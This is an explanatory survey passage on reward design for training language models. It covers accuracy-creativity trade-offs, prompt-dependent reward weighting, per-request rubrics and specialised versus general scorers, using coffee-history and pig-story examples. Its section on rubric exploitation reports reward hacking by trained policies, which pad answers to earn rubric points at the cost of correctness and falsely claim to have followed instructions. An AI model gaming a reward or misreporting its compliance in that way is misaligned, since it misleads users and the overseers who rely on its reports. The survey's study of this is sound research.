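Accuracy training doesn't always have such side effects. When Chen, Asai and colleagues applied their all-or-nothing accuracy reward to Qwen3-4B, the share of false claims in its long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, while its Arena-Hard score barely moved, from 12.6 to 12.5. HARPO's accuracy-only run, by contrast, cut the general score by more than half. One possible reason is that Chen, Asai and colleagues penalised only claims that contradicted the evidence, whereas HARPO's scorer penalises anything the source doesn't support. Chen's team also stopped training if any of their general-ability scores fell by more than 10%, which limited how far those scores could drop. They didn't test creative writing separately.

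The best evidence for a trade-off comes from temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. If a possible next word has score z, the model picks it with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose a model is asked to name a country that grows coffee and gives scores of 4 to Brazil, 2 to Ethiopia and 0 to Norway. Raising T from 1 to 2 makes the correct answers more varied, because the chance of Ethiopia rises from 12% to 24%, but it also makes wrong answers more common, because the chance of Norway rises from under 2% to 9%.

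He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, found this pattern in practice. They asked Llama models factual questions with at least three correct answers, 50 times each, and defined creativity as the number of different correct answers. Raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both creativity and the error rate. This is a trade-off for a model that uses one temperature for everything, but developers can set a low temperature for histories and a high one for stories. Also, giving varied correct answers to trivia questions is very different from writing a good plot.

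*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines the related mathematical question of whether a generator can avoid all invalid outputs and still cover all the valid ones. One algorithm it discusses learns to avoid invalid outputs but loses variety as it does so. The set of valid outputs is fixed in that setting, but a request for a story changes the set by making a pig in a rocket valid.

Comparisons between models suggest the opposite. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 models the same 80 tasks and scored each response for both imagination and hallucination. Of the 189 correlations they calculated between types of imagination and types of hallucination, 23 remained significant after correction for the number of tests and for other explanations, such as general ability. In 22 of those, more imaginative models hallucinated less.

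Part of this correlation may come from the scoring, because novelty counts as imagination only if the prompt allows it. Tang and colleagues also calculated scores without that condition and adjusted for components that the two scores share, so the scoring probably doesn't explain all of it. But a correlation between models can't establish that making a model more imaginative would make it hallucinate less, although they call imagination an "antidote" to hallucination. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, yet each of them makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, better models could be more imaginative and more accurate even if raising any one model's temperature causes more errors.

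Experiments that change a single model give mixed results. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* reports opposite effects from two methods meant to reduce hallucination. In one, the model drafts a response, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises. This made the wording of stories from two Llama models about 5% to 8% more varied. The other method subtracts the predictions of one of the model's earlier layers from those of its final layer. It reduced variety by about 8% in the smallest Llama model and by 2% to 3% in the others. A fixed trade-off between accuracy and creativity does not easily explain this difference.

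Model size may matter too. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained three Qwen3 models on the word-association game Codenames. The largest, with eight billion parameters, improved on eight of ten creativity tests and became slightly worse at reasoning. The two smaller models became better at reasoning but less creative. Reasoning isn't the same as factual accuracy, but this reversal suggests that HARPO's results on Qwen3-4B may not hold for a much larger model.

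*CREATE* (2026) tests how well models find creative chains of connections between concepts. Scores fell as the researchers required more of the connections in each chain to be true. The drop alone doesn't show a trade-off, because a stricter filter can only remove chains. But the open-source models' scores fell much more than those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best when every connection had to be true. These two models can probably recall more true connections, so they rely less on made-up ones.

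## How can a reward be made to depend on the task?

HARPO's gate applied one rule to every prompt. A developer can treat a history of coffee and a story about a pig differently by scoring several qualities of a response separately and weighting each one according to the prompt. The weights may come from a small network, statistics of the training data or a person. A language model can also write new criteria for each request.

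### Fixed weights and weights that follow the prompt

Suppose a scorer rates each reply from 0 to 1 on grounding, meaning how well the evidence supports its claims, and on inventiveness. A sober reply gets 0.9 for grounding and 0.2 for inventiveness, and an imaginative reply gets the reverse. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w × grounding + (1 − w) × inventiveness

| Weight on grounding (w) | Sober reply | Imaginative reply |
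|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every prompt | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 for a factual request | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 for a story | 0.27 | 0.83 |

With a fixed weight of 0.6, the sober reply scores higher even when the user asked for a bedtime story. Lowering the weight to 0.4 would fix this, but the wrong reply would then score higher on factual requests. When the weights depend on the prompt, the right reply scores higher in both cases, by a wide margin.

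The sober reply outscores the imaginative one by 0.7w − 0.7(1 − w), or 1.4w − 0.7, which is zero when w is one half. A modest error in the weight therefore doesn't change which reply wins. If a story prompt gets a weight of 0.3 on grounding instead of 0.1, the imaginative reply still wins by 0.69 to 0.41. If the weight rises above one half, however, the sober reply wins, and training will push the policy towards answering a request for a pig story with facts about pigs.

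The grounding weight at which the preferred reply changes depends on the replies being compared. If one reply scores a higher for grounding and b lower for inventiveness than another, the order flips at w = b/(a + b). Suppose the imaginative reply is instead a mostly accurate history that includes the goatherd Kaldi as fact, and it scores 0.8 for grounding and 0.4 for inventiveness. Then a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, so the order flips at a weight of two thirds. A weight of 0.6 would still favour this history, by 0.64 to 0.62. One fabrication barely lowers the grounding score of a long reply, so factual requests may need a grounding weight well above one half.

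### A network that sets the weights

Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced ArmoRM, an early reward model whose weights depend on the prompt, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They argued that fixed weights are too rigid because safety matters a lot when a prompt could provoke a dangerous answer but little when someone wants help with mathematics.

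ArmoRM has eight billion parameters and starts from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. One added layer predicts 19 ratings of a response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called a gate takes the model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The gate doesn't receive the response, so a policy can't change the weights by what it writes.

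Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on ten preference datasets without specifying the task, adjusting it so that the weighted score ranked the preferred responses higher. The gate can therefore learn to treat histories and stories differently only if the preferences in those datasets differ between the two. It also can't weight a quality that the model doesn't score. Without a rating for inventiveness, the gate could make correctness count for less in a story but couldn't directly reward a surprising plot.

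On RewardBench, a test in which reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The Bradley-Terry model it started from scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. But Wang, Xiong and colleagues didn't test ArmoRM with fixed weights, so its advantage over the Bradley-Terry model could come from the detailed ratings, the extra data or a correction that removed the link between each rating and verbosity.

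*reward-lens* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about the gate. It measured how far through a reward model's layers the preference between two responses takes shape. In an ordinary Skywork model this happened at about 90% of the depth on nearly every pair, while in ArmoRM the depth varied widely. A prompt-dependent gate might produce this variation, but the two models differ in other ways too.

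*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) replaces the fixed list of ratings with a bank of written criteria. A selector uses the prompt to retrieve the most relevant criteria, which have learned weights. Training cycles through fitting the weights, searching for difficult pairs and revising the bank. This could add a criterion for inventiveness to the bank, but the selector would still have to retrieve it for the right prompts.

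Some methods with similar descriptions don't adapt to the prompt. *SAW* (2026) changes its weights during training, but calculates them from the scores in each batch, so coffee and pig prompts in the same batch share the same weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, average the ratings. They also found that adding a separately trained rating model to a Bradley-Terry model could make it worse at choosing among many responses, because detailed ratings are scarce and the rating model was weak. A gate would have the same problem, since correct weights can't make poor ratings accurate.

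### Weights set by the data

The gate's own contribution may be small, at least on safety. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, trained a model to rate responses on ten safety rules, such as one against discrimination, and compared several ways of combining the ratings:

| Weights | Accuracy on RewardBench safety tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% |
| Equal | 85.5% |
| Gate like ArmoRM's | 86.0% |
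| ENCORE | 88.5% |

ENCORE gives less weight to rules with scattered ratings. It measures scatter by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where each p is the share of responses that received a particular rating. The weight of rule k is then

w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / Σ e^(−H_j/τ)

where the sum runs over all the rules and τ, normally 2, controls how strongly scatter counts. Suppose one rule gives 90% of responses the same rating and the rest another, while a second rule spreads its ratings evenly over five values. Their entropies are about 0.33 and 1.61, so their weights are about 0.66 and 0.34.

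The justification is mainly empirical. In about 70,000 pairs of responses, the rules with more scattered ratings were worse at identifying the response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. Li and colleagues also prove that training would give almost no weight to a rule whose ratings are unrelated to the preferences. But low scatter doesn't guarantee accuracy. A rule that gives nearly every response the same rating gets a high weight even if its few exceptions are mistakes.

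Almost all of ENCORE's lead over the gate came from one of the five sets of safety prompts, where ENCORE scored 91.9% and the gate scored 77.2%. The gate scored slightly higher on harmless requests that sound dangerous, with 73.6% to ENCORE's 72.4%. Recognising the kind of request may matter most for these requests, but the difference is too small to prove it.

Since ENCORE sets its weights once for all prompts, it can't handle tasks that demand opposite behaviour. If a collection mixed histories and stories, its ratings for inventiveness would probably vary widely, because histories would be rated low and stories high. ENCORE would then reduce the weight on inventiveness everywhere, including in stories. Li and colleagues say the method could be added to designs that select rules for each prompt, which seems a better use for it here.

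### A weight that a person chooses

Developers can also train several models that weight the rewarded qualities differently. A user or developer then identifies the task and picks a model to suit it. This is useful only if the qualities conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tried to predict before training when one model can improve two qualities at once.

They used an extension of DPO in which a weight w on helpfulness sets the balance with a second quality. Ordinary DPO fits the probability sigmoid(βd), where d measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the more helpful response and away from the other. The extension replaces this with

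sigmoid( (βd − (1 − w)m) / w )

where m is how much better the more helpful response is on the second quality. If the more helpful response is worse on that quality, m is negative, and a smaller shift towards it is enough to reach the same probability. Reducing w strengthens this effect.

Tsoi and Dönmez took two measurements in advance. The conflict rate is the share of training pairs in which the two qualities favour different responses. The correlation shows whether the starting model's more helpful answers also tend to score higher on the second quality. Seven pairs of qualities gave eight tests, because they trained separately for longer and shorter answers:

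| Quality paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Correlation | Did both improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (human ratings) | 2.7% | 0.98 | At every weight |
| Coherence (human ratings) | 6.7% | 0.91 | At every weight |
| Complexity (human ratings) | 20.2% | 0.10 | At two of five weights |
| Greater length (human ratings) | 22.6% | −0.16 | At one weight |
| Brevity (human ratings) | 77.4% | 0.16 | Never |
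| Honesty (GPT-4 ratings) | 18.1% | 0.85 | Never |
| Instruction following (GPT-4 ratings) | 16.4% | 0.88 | Never |
| Truthfulness (GPT-4 ratings) | 19.2% | 0.81 | Never |

The measurements predicted the results well for the human-rated data. Correctness and coherence rose with helpfulness, so a setting for choosing between them would be unnecessary, but brevity and helpfulness traded off. The predictions failed for the GPT-4-rated data, and the second quality got worse at every weight despite high correlations.

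Much of that failure may come from repetitive text. The models trained on GPT-4 ratings wrote up to about 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of some models' answers repeated a four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a repetition penalty, the scores for both qualities rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which fits the predictions better. But the new answers also differed in wording and content, and ArmoRM scored both versions, so it is unclear whether the answers improved or ArmoRM just gives repetitive text lower scores. Each model was also trained only once.

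Neither dataset rates inventiveness, so we don't know how often it conflicts with grounding. A dial also applies one weight to everything the model writes, so the user would have to change the setting between the coffee question and the pig story, and no single setting would suit both a novel and its factual author's note.

### A rubric for each request

Instead of weighting a fixed list of qualities, a language model can write a list for the request in hand. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a shift in recent research from fixed rubrics to ones generated for each request. The arithmetic is usually still a weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as

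reward = Σ w_k × s(c_k, x, y)

where c_k is a criterion and s is the score for meeting it. The criteria themselves now depend on the prompt x. A rubric for the history of coffee could include "claims match the historical evidence", and one for the pig story could leave that out and include "the journey contains a surprise".

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Each type of task has a fixed main rubric, and the reward model adds one to three criteria for the particular request. The reward model learns from ordinary preference pairs by writing several scored judgements of each response. A judgement of the preferred response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and a judgement of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the preferred response's average.

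The task type comes from a label, and a wrong label would load the wrong main rubric. The five types are chat, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following. There is no type for creative writing, so a bedtime story would probably count as chat, where the main rubric rewards accurate, comprehensive information. The added criteria may not be enough to correct this. In one published example, the main rubric has a weight of 0.6 and three added criteria have 0.1 each, so the three together count half as much as the main rubric.

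The added criteria can also be wrong for the task. When a user asked about Atlantis, PaTaRM wrote criteria for historical accuracy, depth and cultural context, and marked the reply down for its dates. These criteria suit an encyclopaedia entry but would work poorly for a bedtime story about Atlantis.

PaTaRM also writes its criteria after reading the response, so two replies to the same request may be judged on different criteria. In an example about cleaning a showerhead, the weaker reply was judged on comprehensiveness and the stronger one wasn't. If the added criteria counted equally within each judgement, the main rubric also made up about half of the stronger reply's score but little more than a quarter of the weaker one's. The stronger reply still won, but a policy might learn to write replies that lead the reward model to choose favourable criteria. For example, an atmospheric account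 of Kaldi might lead it to add vividness as a criterion.

With the same eight-billion-parameter base model and training data, PaTaRM scored 78.7% on RMBench, another test of reward models, and a Bradley-Terry model scored 70.3%. On RewardBench, PaTaRM scored lower, with 84.3% against 86.3%. The benefit of mixing fixed and generated criteria is uncertain. In a separate comparison, fixed criteria alone scored 80.4%, generated criteria alone 81.2% and the combination 81.4%, but generated criteria alone did best on the hardest chat questions.

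Other designs differ in how specific the rubric is. *AdaRubric* (2026) writes one rubric per type of task and reuses it, which makes evaluation more than 95% cheaper than writing one per request. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer screen. It predicts a category, retrieves its rubric and adds at most two checks, each based on explicit wording in the request. This prevents the model from inventing requirements, but the added checks miss expectations that people rarely state, such as that false statements are welcome in a bedtime story. *Open Rubric System* (2026) chooses and weights criteria for each pair of responses. It scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1 for the best open scalar model, though it used a judge with 235 billion parameters.

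### Rubrics written before the response

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, avoid shifting standards by writing the rubric from the request alone and using it for every response. Their system, ReVeR, divides the criteria into hard rules, which a response either meets or fails, and principles, which earn 0 to 100 points:

reward = hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

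The second part is always below 1, so quality can't make up for a broken rule. Suppose the rubric for a history of coffee has one principle, liveliness, and two hard rules: the reply must cover coffee's origin and must not present legend as fact. An accurate but dull reply that earns 20 points for liveliness gets 2.20, while a lively one that earns 90 points but presents the legend of Kaldi as history gets 1.89.

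This protects factual answers well, but it makes misreading the task more harmful. If the system wrote the same rule against legends for a bedtime story, the dull reply would win however good the other one was. With a weighted sum, enough inventiveness might have made up for breaking the rule.

ReVeR's judge can run short programs to check rules that involve counting. In one test, a user asked for college advice that used the letter p at least 15 times. A program counted 16 in one reply and 13 in the other, so ReVeR chose correctly in all six runs. A rival judge that only read the replies chose the wrong one every time.

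Across 11 sets of comparisons, ReVeR's two versions averaged 68.1% and 69.1%, while PaTaRM averaged 58.0%. ReVeR's base model was newer than PaTaRM's and had half as many parameters. Without Liu and Wang's training, that base model averaged 57.0%. ReVeR's lead over PaTaRM was largest on instruction following, but PaTaRM scored higher on ordinary chat in RewardBench, with 90.9% to ReVeR's 85.4%.

The higher average came from further training that rewarded the rubric writer whenever its rubric put the preferred response first. This training made the rubrics less like those of human experts, and on instruction-following prompts a combined measure of agreement fell from 46.3 to 38.1. Generic qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Liu and Wang explain that hard rules often leave two responses tied, which earned no reward, while graded principles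 separate them. A rubric writer trained this way could add accuracy to the rubric for a pig story only because accuracy usually helps to pick the preferred response.

How the scores are added up matters too. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that a fixed sum can give different sets of verdicts the same reward. A story that includes the pig but has no surprise may tie with one that has a surprise but no pig. Their method, borrowed from exam scoring, estimates how much each verdict reveals about overall quality, and it raised a policy's average score by 1.7 points. It assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is reasonable for a well-chosen rubric for one request but not for a list that includes both strict accuracy and free invention.

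### How a policy exploits a rubric

Even a rubric written for the right task may reward the wrong behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, each with its own rubric. Three strong judging models then compared it with the original model. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but chose the original on 78.4% when judging without them.

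On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics caused this, because 90.2% of their weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for verified correctness or things to avoid. A rubric for the history of coffee might give points for mentioning Yemen, the fifteenth century and how people discovered the drink. Adding the legend of Kaldi could earn the last point without a penalty. The researchers didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so this explanation is untested.

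A weak judge makes the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini judged the criteria during medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge in training, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A policy can also get a higher score from the judge by claiming to have followed the instructions. Liu and Wang trained a policy with a rival rubric model whose judge only read the responses. On a test of 541 prompts with explicit instructions, 56 of the policy's responses ended with such a claim, compared with one of the original model's. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. With ReVeR as the reward, at most two responses contained such a claim.

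Reading the judge's explanations won't always reveal these faults. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' criticisms with human ones and found that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed criticism. In one example, a judge chose the better of two accounts of the French Revolution because of its structure. It called both accurate, although a person had found errors in the one it rejected. A judge like that could list accuracy in its rubric and still choose based on style.

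*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. But random omission can't correct a rubric that mistakes the task. If the rubric treats "Tell me about Kaldi" as a history question when the user wants the legend, the remaining criteria will still favour the history. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics before training begins. *C2* (2026) addresses bad rubrics by training a reward model on misleading rubrics as well as helpful ones. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 78.5% on preference tests, matching a standard reasoning reward model that used rubrics from a model four times as large.

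## Is it better to train with one general reward model or several specialised ones?

A developer can also give each kind of task its own scorer. For example, a factual checker can score a history of coffee and a judge of writing can score a story about a pig, so neither has to apply different standards to different tasks. Several large training programmes work this way, but their reports don't compare the results with those of a single general reward model. Smaller controlled experiments suggest that a general model would often do as well, at least when the tasks reward similar qualities.

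### Thirty scoring services for one policy

Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of specialised rewards for training a language model with 80 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics, logic, science and code. A small language model checked whether each final answer matched the known one, and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) tested code in 36 programming languages.

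A later stage covered general tasks, with more than 30 scoring services for 16 sub-topics. It centred on a generative reward model that compares each response with a reference answer. The reference is the correct answer to a factual question but only a point of comparison for creative writing, so a good story can differ from it.

Other services are narrower. For tasks about understanding a text, a consistency model scores answers to objective questions and a comparative reward model scores open-ended ones. For knowledge questions, Tencent combines hallucination detectors with models of user experience. For creative writing, reward models compare pairs of responses, while automatic checks test whether the policy followed the instructions. The description of the creative-writing service mentions no hallucination detector, so the policy should not lose reward for the pig's rocket.

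This is close to what the coffee and pig requests call for, but the report gives little evidence that it works better than a general reward model. Tencent compares Hunyuan-A13B with other developers' models, such as OpenAI's o1, which differ in size and training data. Its text generation tests measure length control and how well the model follows complex instructions, but not the quality of stories.

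### Training one domain at a time

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a policy on one domain after another, with a different reward for each. A general reward model with 72 billion parameters scored the policy's responses to everyday requests. Programs then checked whether it followed explicit instructions (such as word limits) and whether it solved mathematics and programming contest problems correctly. Finally, a language model compared the policy's fixes for real software with fixes written by people.

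Training on one domain can damage what a model learned in another, so Wang and colleagues tested the policy after every stage. These are the results for their model with eight billion parameters:

| Latest training stage | ArenaHard (conversation) | IFEval (instructions) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | SWE-bench (software repair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
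| Everyday requests | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Explicit instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming contests | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

Later training stages reduced earlier gains only slightly. The final scores for conversation, instruction following and mathematics are each about two points below their peaks. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the small changes to noise in the tests and the choice of which saved version of the model to keep.

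The large loss came from training with the general reward model, which lowered the instruction-following score by more than 20 points. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. First, the model rewarded qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict instructions. For example, a model that rewards thoroughness may score a 90-word history of coffee above one that meets the user's 50-word limit. Second, the training requests resembled those in the test.

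The instruction checker had the opposite fault. It would give full marks to a badly written summary as long as the summary stayed within the word limit. For a version of the model that always reasons before answering, Wang and colleagues combined the two rewards:

reward = 1 + sigmoid(z), if the response follows every instruction

reward = 0, if it doesn't

Here z is the general reward model's score, measured in standard deviations from the average for responses to the same prompt. A response that follows the instructions earns about 1.73 if it scores one standard deviation above average and about 1.27 if it scores one below. This resembles HARPO's gate, with instruction-following in place of faithfulness. Training with this reward limited the damage to conversation but didn't prevent it. A larger model trained this way still fell from 93.1 to 90.2 on ArenaHard.

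Wang and colleagues argue that their domains mostly reward compatible behaviour, since less repetition and fewer hallucinations help in almost every domain. They expect serious forgetting when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one, particularly if the prompts are similar. The prompts for a history of coffee and a bedtime story about coffee are similar, and their rewards conflict sharply, so the small losses in the table are weak evidence that a policy could learn these two tasks one after the other.

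### How later programmes divide the rewards

The successor to this model uses a similar mixture of rewards in a different order. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, report these scorers for some of the main tasks:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | A program that checks each one |
| Everyday requests and creative writing | A generative reward model that compares pairs of responses |
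| Questions about long documents | A language model as judge |
| Programming contests | Test cases |
| Software repair | Tests where the code can run, otherwise a language model |

Yang and colleagues begin training with explicit instructions and introduce the general reward model later, an order that Wang and colleagues had tried and found much worse. Yang and colleagues prefer it because their new generative reward model barely affects instruction following. They also changed the training data and added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so the reward model may not be the only reason this order works better for them.

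Yang and colleagues combine domains only when they don't interfere with each other. When they trained science questions, tool use and structured output together, no test scores fell. But adding other domains to the training on long documents made the model worse at unrelated tasks. They acknowledge that careful ordering "does not fully eliminate capability drift".

Other developers describe similar divisions. *Step 3.5 Flash* adds rubrics for research reports to the checkers and generative reward model discussed earlier, and marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, models that score outcomes and generative reward models. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can test, while generative reward models are harder to exploit but give less consistent scores. Developers therefore have practical reasons to use several kinds of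 reward even when the tasks don't conflict.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

In programmes like these, the prompts and the reward change together, so it is hard to tell which causes an improvement. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model without chatbot training, on 5,000 prompts in each run. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions with known answers, open-ended chat requests or a mixture. The reward came either from a checker or from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model that was not given the known answers.

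| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
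| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics and half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half mathematics and half chat, checker for mathematics | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Training on chat with the general reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Training on mathematics also improved conversation, but its best AlpacaEval score was 35.1, compared with 61.2 after training on chat. Longer answers explain only part of this advantage. After a correction for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 62.8 for the model trained on mathematics.

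Both the reward and the prompts affected conversational performance. Replacing the checker with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 12.7 points on web questions but only 4.4 points on mathematics prompts, probably because a judge has little reason to prefer one correct solution to a problem over another.

The last two rows give the most direct comparison between a general reward and specialised ones, because they use the same prompts. Using the checker for the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. But Yin and colleagues trained twice with the single reward model, and the other run scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 52.5 on AlpacaEval. The MATH500 gain could be chance, but the AlpacaEval loss is larger than the difference between those two runs.

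Results on Qwen3-8B-Base, which is twice as large, were similar. Chat training with the reward model reached 81.0 on MATH500 and 63.6 on AlpacaEval, while mathematics training with a checker reached 82.4 and 35.6. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as a chatbot, improved much less at reasoning and code. Its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 47.2 after chat training and to 46.8 after mathematics training, and its HumanEval score rose from 54.9 to 56.7 in both cases. The large gains in code on the Qwen models therefore probably came mostly from bringing out abilities they already had. Chat training still had the advantage in conversation on the Llama model, scoring 35.1 on AlpacaEval compared with 23.3 for mathematics training.

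This is good evidence that not every task needs its own reward. It is weaker evidence about tasks that demand opposite behaviour, because correctness and clear reasoning help with both mathematics problems and most chat requests. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already recognise some correct reasoning, which would explain the transfer. But that ability wouldn't help the model decide when to reward a response for making up a person, such as a goatherd.

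### Stories and facts under one reward model

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, come closer to the contrast between fact and fiction. They trained policies on about 7,500 real user requests with one general reward model. The policies wrote out their reasoning before each answer, but the reward model scored only the answer. The tests included creative writing and PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts:

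| Policy | Creative writing, before | Creative writing, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 80.9 | 30.5 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.7 | 84.3 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 65.7 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.0 | 75.6 | 21.8 | 22.5 |

Creative writing improved by about five points in three of the four policies, and PopQA scores hardly changed in any of them, so one general reward can improve stories without reducing factual recall. But PopQA tests short answers, whereas the false claims reported in FLAME appeared when training made long answers more detailed. A policy could keep its PopQA score and still add false claims to long answers, such as the Kaldi story in a history of coffee.

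The choice of reward model greatly affected the results. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with ArmoRM, whose weights depend on the prompt, its creative writing score fell from 75.1 to 63.3. ArmoRM is older and generally weaker, so this isn't a fair test of prompt-dependent weights. Training with a newer Skywork reward model produced the best conversation scores, but the policy's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 to 47.7. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside conversation, but the drop on MMLU-Redux is an exception.

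### What one scorer costs

A general reward model may judge specialised work poorly. Wang and colleagues kept mathematics prompts out of the training with their general reward model because including them had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2% in an early experiment. Yin and colleagues, however, lost little by using a reward model for mathematics. One possible reason is that their policies were much weaker and most of their test problems were easier, so the reward model distinguished good solutions from bad ones more often.

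A single reward model can also apply a preference to tasks where that preference does harm, as the drop in instruction following at NVIDIA suggests. A larger reward model may reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the smaller models' scores depended more on style and less on overall quality. A general reward model needs the extra capacity because it has to learn many standards, but a very large model then has to score every response in training.

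A general reward model is also weak on prompts unlike those in its training data. Wang and colleagues found that such prompts could make training unstable or even cause it to collapse, so they used only prompts from the reward model's own preference data. A single general model therefore needs broad training data to work across different tasks.

### What many scorers cost

Training with several scorers requires a way to choose which one judges each output. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a router that sends each output to rules, a rubric or both, according to the task's labels. Routing is easier in training than with live requests because developers choose the training prompts and often know where they came from. The labels are less reliable when the prompts come from ordinary conversations, as FLAME's odd classifications suggest.

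Different scorers also use different scales, but this matters less than one might expect. Like HARPO, the NVIDIA programmes used GRPO. It converts each reward r into

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Multiplying all of a scorer's scores by ten doesn't change the advantages, and neither does adding an arbitrary constant to all the scores for one prompt. Three stories with scores of 7, 8 and 9 have the same advantages as three histories with scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9: about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Developers can therefore use separate scorers for stories and histories without matching their scales.

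The scales matter when two scorers judge the same response. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent. A rubric gives each prediction 5 to 25 points, and a checker gives 0 or 1. The developers rescaled the checker's scores to a range of 0 to 25, then combined the two scores, weighting the rubric nine to one over the checker. Without the rescaling, a correct prediction would have gained at most one point from the checker.

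Reward scales also matter when the training method doesn't adjust rewards within each prompt. Yin and colleagues used such a method, with one response per prompt, and divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's. They don't report trying other values. If 20 was too large, the chat half of the mixture had too little influence, which could partly explain why the AlpacaEval score was lower when they used a checker for mathematics.

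Training specialised scorers also divides the available data. Wang and colleagues had about 82,000 preference pairs for their general reward model. Splitting them evenly among 16 sub-topics, the number Tencent has, would leave about 5,100 pairs for each. A narrow task may need fewer examples, but its scorer could no longer learn from the data for the other 15 sub-topics. Tencent avoids some of this problem by sharing general reward models between services.

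Every specialised scorer needs maintenance. Tencent reports that each track has its own reward service, preference data, rules and methods for producing training examples. A change to the policy could expose a new weakness in any of more than 30 services, and nobody has published the cost of maintaining them.

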